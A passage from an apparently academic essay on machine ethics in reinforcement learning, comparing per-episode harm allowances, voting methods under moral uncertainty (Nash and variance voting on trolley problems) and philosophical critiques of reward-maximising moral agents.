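where $R$ is the game score, $v$ the number of violations, $k$ the number allowed and $c$ a small charge for each. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 while the agent is within its allowance and close to 0 once it goes over. With $k = 1$, $c = 1$ and a game score of 34, an episode is worth 34.0 with no killings, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A killing adds about 2.5 to the game score, so the first is still worthwhile for the agent, but the second costs it almost everything.

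To train the agent on this formula, Singh and colleagues gave it a reward at each step equal to the change in $u$ since the previous step, so the rewards added up to the final value of $u$. The agent also had to observe its running totals, which again meant adding information to the state.

The table compares agents with similar game scores, over about 2,400 episodes each.

| Training method | Game score | Episodes with a killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth |
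|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint, 0.5 per episode on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.1$ | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

An agent trained without any ethical penalty scored 37.1 and killed animals in 95% of episodes. The per-episode allowance almost eliminated episodes with more than one killing, and it lowered the agent's game score by about as much as the constraint did. Singh and colleagues also gave a weighted-sum agent the running totals and found that it performed much like other weighted-sum agents, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

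However, the first two rows favour the per-episode method less than they seem to, because the shares imply that its agent killed more animals overall, about 0.56 per episode compared with about 0.49 for the constrained agent. Singh and colleagues are right that good conduct in one episode can't restore a creature harmed in another, but it can't restore one harmed in the same episode either.

A limit on each episode makes more sense when harm builds up during the episode. In the study's second task, an agent was allowed to cut eight units of wood, and each further unit was a violation. The agent allowed one violation per episode had more than one in 10% of episodes, while the constrained agent with the closest game score had more than one in 55%. One training run collapsed in this task, and the study used only three runs per setting in a single game world.

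Help often has this kind of threshold, because spare apples in one game can't feed someone who starved in another. So the case for judging each episode separately is stronger for beneficence than for a ban on killing. But all the tasks in the study are about avoiding harm, so researchers still need to test a version that gives credit only when an agent meets someone's need in that episode.

Averages are sometimes the right measure. Singh and colleagues give the example of a power budget, where overuse on one day can be offset on another. A designer who trains on averages can still report how many episodes went badly, without extra training.

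### Whose account of the good?

To write a reward for helping, a designer has to decide what counts as good for others and how to divide it among them. Total welfare and maximin can give different answers about who should get a single berry, and moral theories differ on much more than that. If nobody knows which theory is right, the designer takes a large risk of being wrong by building one into the reward.

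Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let an agent divide its confidence among several theories. Each theory $i$ gets a *credence* $C_i$, the probability that it is correct, and its own reward $W_i$. The obvious approach is to weight the rewards by credence and add them:

$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i.$$

But the theories may have no common unit. If one theory measures welfare in hours of life and another counts broken promises, converting the hours to minutes would give the first theory sixty times the influence without changing its moral claims.

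Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. In *Nash voting*, every theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and can spend it for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory's voting policy learns to get the best results by that theory's standards, given how the others vote.

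In *variance voting*, theories can't vote tactically. For a single decision, the agent scores each action $a$ as

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the action's value according to theory $i$, $\mu_i$ is that theory's average over all the actions, and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the units.

They tested both methods on small versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit a group of people. The agent can let it hit them, divert it towards two other people, or push a large man in front of it. Here are the values for a group of five, with equal credence in both theories.

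| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Variance-voting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | **0.39** |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −0.20 |

Variance voting chooses to divert the trolley, which is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable to both. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise in the experiments, because each theory used its whole voting budget on its favourite action and the theory with more credence won. For the same reason, the number of people on the track did not affect the decision in a simpler trolley problem with two options. The number did matter when an episode contained two trolley problems, because theories then had a reason to save votes.

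Variance voting has a different flaw, which the berry example from the harvest section illustrates. If the giver has equal credence in total welfare and maximin, the berry goes to agent B, who gains ten steps of life from it, instead of to agent A, who is worst off and would gain three. Suppose the giver could also destroy some of B's food, which would take 40 steps of life from B. Neither theory ranks this option above the others, but adding it changes who gets the berry. The table shows the strength of each theory's preference after dividing by the standard deviation.

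| Options | Total welfare: B over A | Maximin: A over B | Berry goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to A, B or C | 2.38 | 2.12 | B |
| The same, or destroy B's food | 0.35 | 2.31 | A |

The terrible option makes the total-welfare values vary much more, so the difference between giving to A and giving to B looks small by comparison. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they added a "doomsday" button to the trolley problem. The button did not affect Nash voting.

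No voting method avoids all these problems, so the designer has to choose which flaw to accept. According to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, any voting rule without randomness that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) allows theories to differ more than earlier work did, by letting each represent the situation in its own way. Its method plans over sequences of actions and is tested on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, a conflict between beneficence and respect for property. It uses philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which assesses how defensible a decision would look afterwards from each of its possible outcomes. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how the circumstances of a decision affect the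 credence given to each theory, and so the combined result. For example, someone might put more weight on outcomes in an emergency and more on rules in everyday life.

Defenders of a single reward can reply that moral theories often agree in practice. The three frameworks in An and Du's experiment agreed in most of the dilemmas, and few moral theories would permit letting a neighbour starve to save a spare apple. This is a good defence of simple rewards in simple cases. In harder cases, voting makes the designer's assumptions explicit but doesn't remove the disagreement, and somebody still has to choose the theories and how much credence to give each. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, but a survey measures how popular a theory is, and a popular theory can be wrong.

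### Acting for a reason, or for a number

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use the philosophy of reasons to consider whether an agent would be acting morally if it perfectly maximised a reward that encoded the right moral theory. They imagine someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. A person who donates because people are dying responds correctly to the situation, but a person who gives the same money because it looks good, or because most of the doctors have brown eyes, does not.

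One argument against reward-maximising agents is that acting morally requires responding to the facts that make an act right. A reward function turns those facts into a number, and the agent responds to the number. So the agent can do the right thing without acting morally.

Knoks and Slavkovik find that rewards are a poor match for reasons. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, but a standard reward gives it only one number. If an agent earns 0.7 for relieving hunger and 0.5 for keeping a promise, an act that does both earns 1.2, and the total doesn't show which reasons contributed to it. They also point out that such an agent can justify its choice only by saying that it maximised the reward. Dargasz's robot avoids part of this problem by linking each duty to a fact that explains it.

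Knoks and Slavkovik prefer Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' ordered list of values to the other approaches they examine because it rewards each value separately. They still object that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also object to treating the agent's own task as a moral value. If the task ranks above another value, the agent will sometimes put it ahead of morality.

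They accept that if a designer defines a separate moral reward, the policy that maximises it can count as the moral policy, so they don't conclude that reinforcement learners can never act morally. They object more strongly to a Pac-Man agent that learned not to eat ghosts from a mixture of game rewards and moral penalties, because that mixture provides no separate moral standard. The embedded rewards in the apple games are also mixtures, but their designers wrote the ethical part separately first, so a separate standard exists even though the agent receives only the sum.

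A related criticism comes from virtue ethics. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules break down in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and invites agents to exploit it. They want agents to acquire stable dispositions, such as honesty or fairness, that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. One method they recommend starts from a model of virtuous behaviour and penalises the agent for departing from it:

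$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L,$$

where $R$ is the agent's return, $L$ measures how far its choices differ from the model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

But this is still a number to maximise, so it is open to much the same objection as a moral reward. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether any such method can avoid turning moral guidance back into a single reward. Their paper is a research proposal without experiments, so it can't show that trained dispositions would last longer than rewarded habits.

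The strongest reply to both criticisms is that designers need agents to behave well reliably, but don't need them to have moral motives. A hungry neighbour who is given food gets fed regardless of what the giver was maximising. Knoks and Slavkovik cite a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders under which a moral agent is anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil, with no mention of motives. Knoks and Slavkovik think this definition may be too broad, but they agree that we have good reason to design even very simple agents to do more good and less harm.

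This reply seems right about what designers need, but an agent's reasons still matter. An agent that responds to the wrong facts can behave perfectly until those facts stop coinciding with the right ones. In the Ethical Gathering Game, Agent 2 donates without seeing whether Agent 1 is hungry. This works as well as responding to Agent 1's hunger would, as long as Agent 1 is hungry.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose tests that change an agent's incentives or partners and check whether its good behaviour continues. For beneficence, a designer should also check whether the behaviour stops when it no longer helps. Agent 2 would fail that check because it kept donating after Agent 1 had enough. More training on the same reward wouldn't change this.
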